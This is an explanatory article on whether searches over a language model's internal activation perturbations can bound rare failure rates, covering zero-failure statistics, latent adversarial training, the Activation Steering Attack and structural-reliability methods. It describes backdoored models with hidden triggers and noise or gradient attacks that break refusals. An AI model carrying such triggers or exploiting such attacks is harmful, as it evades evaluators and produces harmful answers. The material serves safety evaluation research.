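# Can searches over internal activation perturbations bound the probability of rare deployment failures?

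## What does it mean to bound a rare failure rate?

Rare-failure estimation for language models means estimating how often a model will produce an unacceptable output when such outputs are too rare for ordinary testing to catch. Evaluators usually give the model many inputs and count the failures. They can also add a vector, called a perturbation, to the numbers the model computes on the way to its answer, and search for perturbations that make the model misbehave. It is harder to determine whether such a search can also put an upper limit on how often the unaltered model will fail in use, and much of the difficulty comes from statistical problems that predate language models.

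### The model, the inputs and the judge

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Most current models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector of numbers, and each layer updates that vector, partly using the vectors at other positions. The vector at a given layer and token position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model uses the final activation to compute a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. A sampling rule picks one token, the program appends it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Perturbing an activation in the middle of the stack changes the computation that follows, so a perturbation at a single layer can alter the whole answer.

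The sampling rule has a setting called temperature. At temperature 0, the program always picks the model's top-scoring token, so the same input always gives the same output. At temperature 1, the program draws each token according to the model's probabilities, so the same question can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer another.

The judge is the person or system that decides which outputs count as failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) allows the judge to be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator, as long as it returns a yes or a no. If a judge gives a graded score instead, the evaluator has to choose a threshold. The measured failure rate is the rate at which the judge flags outputs, so it depends on these choices. If the judge misses half of the real failures, the measured rate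 is half the real one, and more sampling won't correct the error.

A model's failure probability also depends on the input distribution, meaning the probability of each input reaching the model. The same model can have very different failure probabilities on coding questions and on requests for medical advice. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) studies the probability that C(M(x)) = 1, where x is an input drawn from the distribution D, M(x) is the model's output on x, and C is a yes-or-no test applied to that output. The failure probability p is this probability for the unperturbed model, and it is well defined only when the input distribution and the sampling rule are both stated.

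The failure probability p depends on two sources of randomness, which input arrives and which output the sampling rule produces. For a fixed input x, let q(x) be the probability that the judge flags a sampled answer. Then p is the average of q(x) over the input distribution. Wu and Hilton worked at temperature 0, where q(x) is either 0 or 1 and only the input is random. The same is true of conventional software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli point out that a program is either right or wrong on each input, but fails at random in service because its environment supplies inputs at random.

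The randomness in a language model's output is substantial at ordinary temperatures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests, sampling one answer per request at temperature 0 and 10,000 at temperature 1. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests at temperature 0, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them at temperature 1. For Phi-4 the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%. These are shares of requests, so they aren't failure probabilities, though they do show how many requests have a small but nonzero q(x).

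Averaging also hides how the risk is spread across queries. A failure probability of one in a million could mean that every query has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer, or that one query in a million contains a trigger that produces a bad answer every time. Random sampling treats these cases alike, but a search doesn't, because in the second case there is something specific to find.

### Existence, estimate and upper limit

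Claims about rare failures differ in strength and are easy to confuse. The weakest is that a failure can occur, meaning that the failure probability p is greater than zero. One flagged output from the unperturbed model proves this, if the input could really arrive in deployment. A flagged output from a perturbed model does not, because real inputs might never produce the perturbed activation. A stronger claim is an estimate, such as that p is about one in a million. Stronger still is an upper limit with a stated confidence, such as that p is at most one in a million, at 95% confidence.

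An experiment by Nazeri and colleagues shows how far apart the lower and upper bounds on a failure probability can be. They asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive, judged its answers using a list of forbidden words, and used a direction in the model's activations to steer a search towards harmful answers. The unaltered model assigns an exact probability to each answer, so adding up the probabilities of the harmful answers found gives a proven lower bound on the failure probability for that one prompt. At temperature 1, this bound was about 4 in 10 million. The search gave no upper bound, so that had to come from ordinary sampling. With the same small budget of 1,000 generated tokens, sampling gave an upper bound of 5.2%, more than 100,000 times the lower bound.

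A decision to release a model usually depends on an upper bound on its failure rate. A lack of proof that the model fails is a poor reason to release it, even though such proof may be a reason to hold it back. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* states that anyone who takes a quantitative approach to risk in critical software must express the requirement in numbers and then demonstrate rigorously that the system meets it. An estimate doesn't demonstrate this, because it can be too low. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to forecast the highest failure probability of any single query in a much larger deployment. Their better method was too low 34% of the time and a simpler baseline 72% of the time. They note that even an unbiased method would be too low half the time. Such forecasts are useful for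 deciding where to look, but a regulator who needs an upper bound would want to know how far too low they can be.

The upper limit can also be misused as a best guess of the failure rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a 95% limit chosen out of caution can backfire when someone uses it in a later calculation. Suppose one model has passed 100 tests and another 10,000. The first model's limit is a hundred times higher only because evaluators have tested it less, so the difference between the limits reflects the amount of testing and is not evidence that the first model fails more often. The same paper recommends starting from an explicit prior that includes what the analyst already knows. This is sound advice when there is a record of similar cases, but for a new model's rarest behaviour, the prior may be exactly what people disagree about.

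### How much a clean test can support

Suppose an evaluator runs n independent trials, each with a fresh input from the distribution and one sampled output, and the judge flags none of them. If the failure probability is p, a single trial passes with probability 1 - p, and all n pass with probability (1 - p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean run would have been only 5% likely:

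(1 - p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 - p) = ln 0.05, which is about -3.0. For small p, ln(1 - p) is very nearly -p. So np is about 3, and the limit is

p ≈ 3/n

This is the zero-failure bound, which medical researchers have used for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch et al., 1995) recommended it to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero, and described it as valid for more than 30 patients. The 95% means that if the true rate were above the limit, a test of this size would find no failures less than 5% of the time. It is not a 95% probability that this particular model is safe. Raising the confidence to 99% takes fairly few extra trials, since it only raises the 3 to 4.6. Lowering the limit can take many more, because halving it doubles the number of trials needed.

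| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on p | Daily failures at that limit, with a billion queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that ChatGPT alone received more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025. Jones and colleagues contrast volumes of this order with evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries. A model with a true failure probability of one in a million per query would get through a 10,000-query test with no failures 99% of the time, but would fail about a thousand times in a day of a billion queries.

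Butler and Finelli made the same kind of calculation for flight-control software. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, a tester with one copy would need an expected 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, to observe a single failure. With 10,000 copies, it would still take 114 years. Language models are easier to test in one respect, because evaluators can run many copies in parallel and need not wait for a flight to end. A well-funded laboratory could collect three million short answers, but three billion would be much harder, particularly for long tasks in which a model acts over many steps and a judge has to assess every attempt.

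The 3/n limit also requires the trials to be independent draws from the input distribution that matters. Angell and colleagues collected over three million answers from each model, which would support a limit of one in a million if each answer came from an independently drawn request, but the answers came from only 313 requests. They provide a lot of information about the randomness of the output on those requests and very little about other requests. Test prompts also often differ from deployment traffic, and developers have begun to sample inputs that are closer to it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes running a candidate model on realistic conversation contexts before release. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), this gave better rate estimates than a set of deliberately challenging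 prompts in 6 of 9 categories of disallowed content. More realistic inputs make the 3/n limit more relevant to deployment but don't lower it.

### Why look inside the model

When the failure probability p is far below 1/n, a sample of n inputs almost always contains no failures. Wu and Hilton observe that this result cannot distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20. An obvious remedy is to search for inputs that cause failures, which works well for some failures but may never work for others.

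In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could write newspaper articles with false dates, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies in them and carry on behaving well. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* gives a cleaner example, in which a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input (a scrambled 256-bit number). Finding an input that produces one chosen hash is computationally infeasible, but anyone who knows how the function works and treats its output as random can easily estimate the probability of that hash as about 1 in 2^256. This estimate depends on the assumption that the output behaves as if random, and no feasible amount of sampling could check the estimate.

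Activations are also easier to search than text. Text is discrete, so an evaluator can swap one token for another but can't move partway between them, and the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their length. Activations are vectors of real numbers, which an evaluator can change by as little as desired. The evaluator can therefore compute a gradient, the direction in which a small change most increases the score of a bad output, and follow it step by step. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that searches over tokens often find no triggering input for the rarest outputs and therefore return an estimate of exactly zero, which is about the worst possible error for safety purposes. Working with activations reduced this problem.

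In Wu and Hilton's experiments on transformers with one to four layers, methods that searched over inputs and reweighted the results beat methods that extrapolated from activations, though both beat plain sampling. The case for using activations rests mostly on failures that input search cannot reach, and small models with random-looking inputs have few of those.

Searching over activations instead of inputs loses the connection to p, the failure probability. A search over perturbations returns either a vector that makes the model fail or nothing, and neither result is a probability. The failure probability depends on the inputs that people and programs actually send, and an activation constructed by a search might arise from one input in a thousand or from none that anyone could write. Parulekar and Liu address this by fitting a probability distribution to the activations that sampled inputs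 produce, then estimating how much of that distribution leads to failure. They acknowledge that their method's theoretical guarantee applies to the real activations only to the extent that the fitted distribution matches them. There are almost no samples to check that match in the far tail, where the failures are.

An upper bound is even harder to establish. Each failure that a search finds can add to a lower bound, if we can compute its probability under the unperturbed model. An upper bound must also cover the failures that the search missed. To replace three million failure-free trials with a search over perturbations, an evaluator therefore needs an argument that uses the search result to bound the total probability, over real inputs and sampled outputs, of all failures that could still occur. The argument also needs its own stated confidence level.

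## How does a search over activation perturbations work?

The idea of searching a model's internal state grew out of adversarial training, in which a developer looks for inputs that make a model misbehave and then trains the model to behave well on them. This helps only with inputs that someone can produce before deployment. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed making the task easier for the adversary (the program that does the searching) by letting it describe an input instead of writing one out in full. He called such a description a pseudo-input. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, reports two conditions that Christiano set. The model must be able to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and the adversary must be able to find a bad pseudo-input easily if one exists. "An input that contains X" is an allowed description, but "whatever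 inputs would make the model want to kill everyone" is not, because no model could pass that test.

### A trigger that nobody can type

One of Christiano's examples shows why a description might succeed where an input can't. RSA-2048 is a very large number from a public factoring challenge, the product of two primes that nobody has found. Suppose a model behaves badly only when its input contains those two primes. The model can easily check for them by multiplying two numbers, but even testers who understood the model perfectly couldn't write a prompt that triggers the failure. Someone may later publish the factors, which could then turn up in ordinary inputs.

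Hubinger also imagines a model that waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers. RSA-2048 has factors, so testers know that a triggering input exists even though they can't write it. When Hubinger wrote, nobody knew whether the Riemann hypothesis had a proof, so testers couldn't have shown that this trigger was possible.

A search over activations might find the bad behaviour without the missing prompt. After the model checks the factors, its activations have to carry the result to the later layers that produce the bad behaviour. If a perturbation can put the same result into the activations, the bad behaviour should appear without the factors.

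### Hubinger's penalty

Relaxed adversarial training is Hubinger's name for training against pseudo-inputs instead of real ones. He treats a pseudo-input as a condition that an input may or may not meet, and penalises the model M by

L_M = P_M(Adv(M)(x) | x ~ deploy) × P_M(C(M, x) | Adv(M)(x), x ~ deploy)

Here x is an input drawn from deployment, Adv(M) is the condition that the adversary proposes, and C(M, x) means that M behaves unacceptably on x. P_M is the probability that an overseer assigns. The overseer is a strengthened version of M, such as a human who can consult M. The penalty is the chance that the condition arises in deployment times the chance that M fails when it does. If the factors of RSA-2048 appear in one query in a billion, and M always fails on those queries, the penalty is one in a billion.

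Computing the penalty already involves estimating the failure probability p. If the overseer's probabilities are right, the product is the chance that the condition holds and the model fails, which can't be more than p. It equals p only if the condition covers every failure. If the model had a second trigger that the adversary missed, p would be higher than the penalty. The adversary could propose a condition that covers every input, but the chance of failure given that condition is p itself. Hubinger makes a similar point about the condition "an input such that M is unacceptable", which leaves the overseer to solve the whole problem.

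Hubinger requires the failure probability to be below a given level whenever the overseer estimates that it is. This is hard because the overseer needs both a good understanding of what deployment inputs will look like and sound judgements about inputs it can't sample, such as those containing the unknown factors. Hubinger concludes that the scheme depends mostly on transparency, meaning how well the overseer can understand the model's internal workings.

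He also considers a model that has no trigger and fails at random. If every failure probability is equally plausible beforehand, and the model behaves acceptably n times in training, the chance of at least one failure in m deployment steps is m/(m + n + 1). After three million clean trials, the chance of at least one failure in the next billion queries is 99.7%. He calls the assumption of equal plausibility conservative, but under this formula, clean trials alone make a failure unlikely only when they far outnumber deployment steps.

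### The surgeon and its budget

*Latent Adversarial Training* (Jermyn, 2022) proposes an adversary that changes a model's internal, or latent, activations rather than its input. Jermyn calls the model being trained the Agent and the adversary the Surgeon. After the Agent processes an input, the Surgeon takes the resulting activations and output and searches for a change to the activations that makes the Agent perform badly. The developer then trains the Agent to perform well despite the change. Jermyn pictures the Surgeon as something like a fuzzer, a simple tool that feeds software odd data until it breaks. He wants it to be simple partly so that it can't develop goals of its own.

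A Surgeon with no limits can always make the model fail. For example, if the model should never output a certain word, the Surgeon can push the final layer's activations towards that word, and its success tells us nothing about the model. Jermyn therefore suggested keeping the Surgeon out of the last few layers, letting it alter perhaps 10% of the activations in a layer, and capping the size of each change.

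A comment under Jermyn's post raises a problem with capping each change separately. The model might register the factors of RSA-2048 by making a single activation very large. A Surgeon limited to small changes couldn't set that activation directly. It would have to find many small changes in earlier layers that combine to raise it, which might be as hard as finding the factors. The commenter suggested capping the total change instead, so that the Surgeon could make one large change or many small ones.

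Whether a perturbation fits within the budget depends on the norm, the rule for measuring its size. Under the L2 norm, the ordinary length of a vector, changing one number by 5 is as large a perturbation as changing a hundred numbers by 0.5 each. Under the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, the second perturbation is ten times as large as the first. No norm is obviously the right one, so two evaluators can search the same model with the same nominal budget but different norms, and allow quite different perturbations.

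### The search, step by step

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether some perturbation would make a model answer a harmful request that it normally refuses. The evaluator first chooses a layer, which divides the model in two. The earlier part turns the input into activations h, and the later part, g, turns those activations into an output. Adding a perturbation δ to the activations makes the output g(h + δ) instead of g(h).

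The choice of layer greatly affects what the search has to find. In the RSA-2048 example, a search at a layer before the model has checked the factors would have to find activations that encode the factors themselves, which is no easier than factoring. A search at a later layer only needs to impose the result of the check. At the very last layers, the search can control the output directly, as Jermyn warned. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that searching over four evenly spaced layers, each with its own budget, usually worked better than using one. The evaluator also chooses which token positions to perturb. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues perturbed only those in the prompt, not the answer.

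Next comes the objective. The judge's yes or no gives the search no slope to follow, so the search uses a loss instead. For a given text y, the loss L(g(h + δ), y) is low when the perturbed model makes y likely and high when it makes y unlikely. There are two ways to use it:

- Untargeted: maximise L(g(h + δ), y), where y is the answer the model ought to give.
- Targeted: minimise L(g(h + δ), y), where y is an example of the bad behaviour.

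Untargeted and targeted searches both require the perturbation δ to satisfy ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. An untargeted search needs no example of the failure, but it may find a perturbation that makes the model output gibberish, since that also makes the right answer unlikely. A targeted search requires knowing roughly what the failure would look like.

The search usually starts with δ at zero or a small random value. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to δ and moves a short distance η along it. For a targeted search this is

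δ ← δ - η∇L

If the new δ is longer than ε, the search shrinks it back to length ε:

δ ← εδ/‖δ‖

If a step makes the perturbation δ longer than the budget allows, the search scales δ back to that limit. With a budget of 10, for example, if a step takes δ to a length of 12.5, the search multiplies every entry by 0.8. This scaling is called projection, and the whole procedure is projected gradient descent.

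In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) added a further limit by clipping the perturbed activations to the range of the unperturbed activations in the same batch. This was meant to make the search less likely to produce irrelevant activations. Clipping keeps each value within a normal range, but the combination of values may still be unlike any the model normally produces.

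The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of steps. An evaluator can also stop as soon as the judge flags the perturbed model's answer. The evaluator needs the judge in either case, because a model can begin with the target words and then refuse, or comply in words the target didn't include. The search can also get stuck where no short step improves the loss, so it makes sense to repeat it from several starting points before giving up.

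Evaluators can also use perturbations that involve no search and take less compute. One is a fixed steering direction, a vector that they compute once, typically by contrasting a model's activations on two sets of text, and then add to the activations on every input. Another is random noise, which takes even less compute. Because the evaluator knows the distribution of the noise, the share of noisy runs that fail is an estimate of the probability of failure under that noise. Optimised perturbations don't provide such an estimate, because the search selects them for causing failure. However, the evaluator chooses the noise distribution, and real inputs don't change activations in the same way.

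### Training against the search

The first experiments with these searches on language models mostly used them for training. Casper and colleagues were interested in failures that developers don't foresee, and did not expect anyone to attack a model's activations in practice. They planted backdoors, hidden behaviours that a specific trigger sets off. Then they trained the models further on data without the triggers, while applying optimised perturbations to the input, optimised perturbations to one hidden layer, or random noise to that layer. For text models, they applied the input perturbations to the vectors that represent the tokens, because text itself has no gradient.

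On an image classifier, perturbing the hidden layer improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness 68% more than perturbing the input did, both for 18 kinds of unfamiliar attack and for backdoors triggered by a patch in the image. The advantage was only 1.5% for backdoors triggered by a natural feature of the image, and about 1% on a text classifier. On Llama-2-7B-chat, perturbing the hidden layer removed planted backdoors better than perturbing the input with one training dataset and worse with another, even though the backdoors were the same. Under some settings, all three methods entrenched the backdoor further.

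These results suggest that the method can help but depends heavily on its configuration. Casper and colleagues say this too, and add that the size of a perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way. That difficulty is a bigger obstacle to converting perturbation size into a probability than it is to training, where a developer can try several size limits and keep the one that works best.

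After that study's untargeted searches, Sheshadri and colleagues used targeted ones and combined them with existing training methods. On Llama-3-8B-instruct, attacks that supply the opening words of a harmful answer succeeded 48.8% of the time before the extra training. Ordinary refusal training cut this to 13.5%, and the full method, which also perturbed token vectors and hidden layers, cut it to 6.8%. For attacks that append an optimised string to the request, the figures were 19.7%, 3.9% and 0.9%. So training against internal perturbations gave at least partial protection against attacks made of real text. The researchers warn that these rates may be too high, because in some cases most of the answers their automatic judge flagged seemed to be false alarms.

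Their backdoor experiment comes closer to the RSA-2048 example. They took five models that other researchers had trained to give harmful help when they saw a secret keyword, and tried to remove the behaviour without using the keyword. A reward model trained to tell safe answers from unsafe ones scored the results, with higher scores meaning safer answers. With the keyword "GlobalWarmingIsReal!" in the prompt, the average score was -10.1 at the start, -4.3 after ordinary preference training, and 2.5 after training with perturbed activations. Adding perturbations improved on ordinary training for all five keywords.

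The search had no access to the keywords, so it must have imposed an internal state similar enough to the triggered one for the training to carry over. This is encouraging evidence for the idea behind Jermyn's Surgeon, but it doesn't test the hard case. The researchers knew roughly what the bad behaviour would be, and recognising a keyword is much simpler than recognising a factorisation. They also didn't examine whether the perturbed and triggered activations were alike. They describe their results as supporting, but not confirming, the hypothesis that such training removes the circuitry behind the bad behaviour.

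### The Activation Steering Attack

More recently, *Probing the Safety Robustness of LLMs in Latent Space* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used perturbations to evaluate 12 open models on 100 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard collection. The basic form of its Activation Steering Attack adds random noise at one layer while the model generates its answer. The researchers repeated this at every layer of each model, making 28 to 80 attempts per request, and used another language model to judge the answers.

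The table gives the share of requests that produced a harmful answer in five of the models. "Best single layer" is the success rate at the layer where the attack worked most often. "Any layer" counts a request as a success if the attack worked in at least one layer.

| Model | No perturbation | Best single layer | Any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 6% | 23% | 52% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 11% | 33% | 77% |
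| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 11% | 43% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18% | 42% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 7% | 43% | 93% |

The "any layer" figures need some caution because each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. The judge agreed with human labels on 79% of a sample of answers. If it wrongly flagged only 5% of harmless answers, and its mistakes were independent, 28 harmless answers to a request would produce at least one false success 76% of the time. Mistakes about the same request probably aren't independent, and Gu and colleagues found that successes clustered on particular requests across many layers, so the real inflation is likely to be smaller. The single-layer figures are less affected by this problem, and they still show that noise alone often overcomes a refusal.

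The direction of the perturbation matters too. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, three random seeds gave best-layer success rates of 42%, 56% and 65%. Gu and colleagues also tried replacing the noise with a single gradient step, computed from a harmful target text. In that comparison, the best-layer rate rose from 41% to 82% on the same model and from 45% to 74% on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. It fell from 69% to 64% on the Llama base model, which has had no safety training. It is unclear why the printed formula adds the gradient of the loss on the harmful text, since a targeted search subtracts it and adding it would seem to make that text less likely.

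Gu and colleagues rescale the noise so that its entries have the same mean and standard deviation as those of the activation, which makes the added vector exactly as long as the activation. They used this large size for all their success rates, so those rates can't show how much smaller a perturbation would have been enough. They did vary the size when measuring the likelihood of the model's original answer, which fell more than twice as steeply along the gradient direction as along a random one.

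Without the rescaling, the Llama models tended to produce strings of repeated words, presumably because the raw noise was far larger than the activations it was added to. A large enough perturbation breaks the model, and the output is then no longer informative about safety.

Even a thorough search at one layer can miss weaknesses at others. When Gu and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to resist the attack, the attack's success rate fell at most layers, but the most vulnerable layer moved from layer 14 to layer 19. An evaluator who tested only layer 14 before and after training would have overstated the improvement.

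### What a hit proves

A hit is a perturbation within the budget that leads the judge to flag the output. It proves that there is an internal state from which the rest of the model fails. If the condition in Hubinger's penalty is that the model is in this state, the hit shows that failure is likely given the condition, but not how often deployment inputs produce that state.

An attack success rate doesn't fill this gap, because it is a share of attempts, whereas the failure probability is a share of the queries that reach the unperturbed model. The 92% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a share of 100 harmful requests, each with 32 chances to fail under noise. Two models could both have a 92% success rate even if one fails on one in a thousand ordinary queries and the other never fails on them. The success rate also depends on the budget. With a large enough budget and access to the last layers,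 a targeted search would succeed on nearly every request, even against a model that never fails in use.

Even with the exact distribution of a model's activations, an evaluator would need to know how far the failure region around a hit lies from ordinary activations, and how widely it spreads, to turn the hit into a probability. A hit is a single point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and the chance that a real input lands exactly on it is effectively zero, so the evaluator has to estimate the chance of landing anywhere in the region.

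## Does the distance to the nearest failing activation give a probability?

Structural engineers have converted distance to failure into a probability of failure for about fifty years. A bridge or a slope has many uncertain quantities, such as the strength of each part and the load on it, and some combinations of them make it collapse. Engineers find the collapsing combination nearest to the average one and convert its distance into a probability. A perturbation search on a language model similarly looks for nearby activations that cause failure, so the same conversion might work for the ones it finds.

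### The reliability index

Suppose a beam's strength averages 60 units with a standard deviation of 8, and the load on it averages 30 units with a standard deviation of 6. Both are normally distributed and independent, and the beam fails when the load exceeds the strength. The margin, strength minus load, averages 30 units with a standard deviation of 10, so the beam fails when the margin is more than 3 standard deviations below its average. The probability of failure is therefore Φ(-3), or about 0.13%, where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean zero and variance one falls below z.

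In 1974, Hasofer and Lind gave this calculation a geometric form that works for any number of uncertain quantities. The engineer first rescales the quantities so that each has mean zero and variance one and no two are correlated. For activations, this step is whitening. If the activations h have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and A is a matrix with AAᵀ = Σ, the whitened activation is

u = A⁻¹(h - μ)

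The mean is now at the origin. The design point u* is the point of the failure region nearest to it, and the reliability index is the distance between them:

β = ‖u*‖

For the beam, β is 3. Broccardo and Royset's *Beyond the Design Point* credits Hasofer and Lind with fixing a flaw in earlier indices, which could change when an engineer rewrote the same failure condition in an equivalent form. β depends only on where the failure region begins, so for a language model it doesn't matter whether the search scores outputs by a loss or by the loss squared, provided the boundary between failure and success stays in the same place.

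The first-order reliability method, or FORM, replaces the boundary of the failure region with a flat one that touches it at the design point, and counts everything beyond the flat boundary as failure. In the direction of the design point, a whitened activation has mean zero and variance one. If it is also normally distributed, the probability of crossing the flat boundary is Φ(-β), so FORM estimates

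p ≈ Φ(-β)

This is exact if the real boundary is flat.

Engineers still use the method. *Label-free physics-informed strength reduction and a neural operator* (2026) applies it to slopes whose soil varies from place to place. Three versions of the calculation gave β between 1.13 and 1.24 and failure probabilities between 10.7% and 13.0%, all within the interval found by random sampling. The design point was also informative because it was a slope with a weak zone below its face, where the soil's cohesion was 72% of its average.

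Failures that common are easy to check by sampling. For rare failures, FORM is attractive because it needs few evaluations of the structure. Barbato, Gu and Conte (2010) put the number at roughly 10 to 100, almost regardless of how small the probability is. Random sampling would need more than 100 million trials to estimate a probability of one in a million with a standard error below 10% of that value, according to the rule in *Reliability analysis of high-dimensional models using low-rank tensor approximations* (2016).

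### A perturbation search as a search for the design point

Most activation searches limit the raw length of the perturbation δ, which can be very different from its whitened length ‖A⁻¹δ‖. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A perturbation of raw length 1 is then a tenth of a standard deviation in the first direction and ten standard deviations in the second. If the activations are normally distributed, ordinary inputs would produce a shift of that size very often in the first direction and almost never in the second.

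To find the design point, the search also has to start from the mean activation instead of the activation for one prompt, and it has to look for the shortest perturbation that causes a failure. One way is to run an ordinary search repeatedly with a shrinking budget until it stops finding failures. Engineers usually use a faster method, the HL-RF iteration, named after Hasofer, Lind, Rackwitz and Fiessler. Let g(u) be a score that is positive when the model behaves well and zero or negative when it fails. Each step treats g as a linear function near the current point and jumps to the nearest place, measured from the mean, where that linear function reaches zero:

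u ← ∇g × (∇g · u - g(u)) / ‖∇g‖²

If g is linear, the method needs only one step. In an example in *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025), it took seven steps to reach a β of 3.56.

Engineers usually start with a stated probability distribution for the soil or the wind, and can transform it exactly into a normal one. Evaluators have only a sample of activations, and whitening standardizes only the mean and covariance, so the result may not be normal. Whitening also depends heavily on what the sample contains. If the sampled activations never vary in some direction, the estimated variance there is zero, every perturbation in that direction becomes infinitely long after whitening, and the search will never use it. A direction like this could encode only a rare trigger, such as the factors of RSA-2048. Adding a small constant to every variance avoids dividing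 by zero, but the choice of constant then determines how far away the trigger appears to be.

The failure region is well defined only if the activation also includes everything the later layers take as input. Except at the very end of the stack, this includes the activations at other token positions, so the number of dimensions grows with prompt length.

### When β gives an upper limit

FORM estimates the failure probability as Φ(-β). Whether this estimate is also an upper limit depends on the shape of the failure region and the distribution of the activations.

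Suppose first that the failure region is convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two failing activations also fails. Then the whole region lies beyond FORM's flat boundary. To see why, imagine a failing activation w on the near side of that boundary. Every point on the line from u* to w would fail too, and the line would begin by heading back towards the mean, so some of those points would be closer to the mean than u*. That is impossible, because u* is the closest failing point. Writing α for the direction from the mean to the design point, every failing activation therefore satisfies α · u ≥ β. If the activations are Gaussian, α · u is a standard normal variable, and

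p ≤ Φ(-β)

The failure region can reasonably be assumed convex in at least one case, when failure means that the model ranks a particular token t first. This happens when t scores higher than every other token. Each of these comparisons has a flat boundary in the space of final activations, so the region where t scores highest is convex. The "shortest accepting vector" that Wu and Hilton compute is the design point of such a region. This argument doesn't apply at an earlier layer, or when a judge who reads whole answers decides what counts as a failure. Two unrelated harmful answers could easily come from separate parts of activation space, with harmless answers in between.

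Now drop the assumption that activations are Gaussian, but keep convexity. The failure region still lies beyond the flat boundary, and Z = α · u still has mean zero and variance one. For any positive number c, whenever Z is at least β, (Z + c)² is at least (β + c)². The average of (Z + c)² is 1 + c², and a quantity that is never negative can't exceed a given level too often without raising its average. So the probability that Z reaches β is at most (1 + c²)/(β + c)². This is smallest when c = 1/β, which gives

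p ≤ 1/(1 + β²)

Marshall and Olkin proved in 1960 that the mean and covariance alone can't give a better limit for a convex region. For β = 5, a distribution that reaches the limit has Z equal to 5 on one input in 26 and -0.2 on all the others. Its mean is zero, its variance is one, and the failure probability is 1/26, or 3.8%. Such a distribution is plausible for a language model, since an internal feature that is off for most inputs and strongly on for a few would have a similar one.

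Finally, suppose the activations are Gaussian but the failure region could have any shape. The evaluator knows only that nothing within distance β of the mean fails. In the worst case everything further out does, so p can be as large as the probability of landing outside that ball. The squared distance from the mean is a sum of d squared standard normal variables, where d is the number of dimensions. This sum has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, so

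p ≤ P(χ²_d ≥ β²)

Activations in Wu and Hilton's models have 512 dimensions, so their squared distance from the mean averages 512, with a standard deviation of 32. A typical activation is therefore about 22.6 units from the mean, and essentially none are within 5. The limit on the failure probability is then essentially 1, the same as without a search.

| Assumptions, in 512 dimensions | Upper limit on p when β = 5 | β needed for a limit of one in a million |
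|---|---|---|
| Gaussian activations, convex failure region | 2.9 in 10 million | 4.75 |
| Known mean and covariance, convex failure region | 3.8% | 1,000 |
| Gaussian activations, failure region of any shape | Essentially 1 | 26 |

A β of 1,000 is about 44 times the length of a typical whitened activation, and a perturbation that large would probably break the model. A β of 26 is less extreme but not much easier to establish, because the evaluator would have to rule out failures throughout a ball that contains all but a millionth of the activations. The required β also grows with the number of dimensions. It would be about 67 for 4,096 dimensions, a common size for one activation in a mid-sized language model.

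The table treats β, the mean and the covariance as known exactly. In practice an evaluator estimates all three, so an upper limit with a stated confidence would also have to allow for estimation error.

### The effect of curvature

A gently curved failure boundary is enough to cause the gap between the convex case and the unrestricted one. Suppose a model behaves well on every activation inside a sphere of radius 100 and fails on every activation outside it, and the sphere's surface is 5 units from the mean at its nearest point. Then β is 5, and FORM gives a failure probability of 2.9 in ten million.

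The centre of the sphere is 95 units from the mean. The squared distance of a random activation from that centre averages 95² + 512 = 9,537, with a standard deviation of 193. The activation fails if the squared distance exceeds 100² = 10,000, which is 2.4 standard deviations above the average. The failure probability is about 0.9%, about 30,000 times FORM's estimate.

The error comes from the other 511 directions. A typical activation is about 22.6 units from the line through the mean and the design point. That far out, the surface has curved inwards, so an activation reaches the surface by moving only 2.4 units, instead of 5, in the direction from the mean to the design point. With two dimensions instead of 512, there would be only one sideways direction, and FORM's estimate would be about 3% too low.

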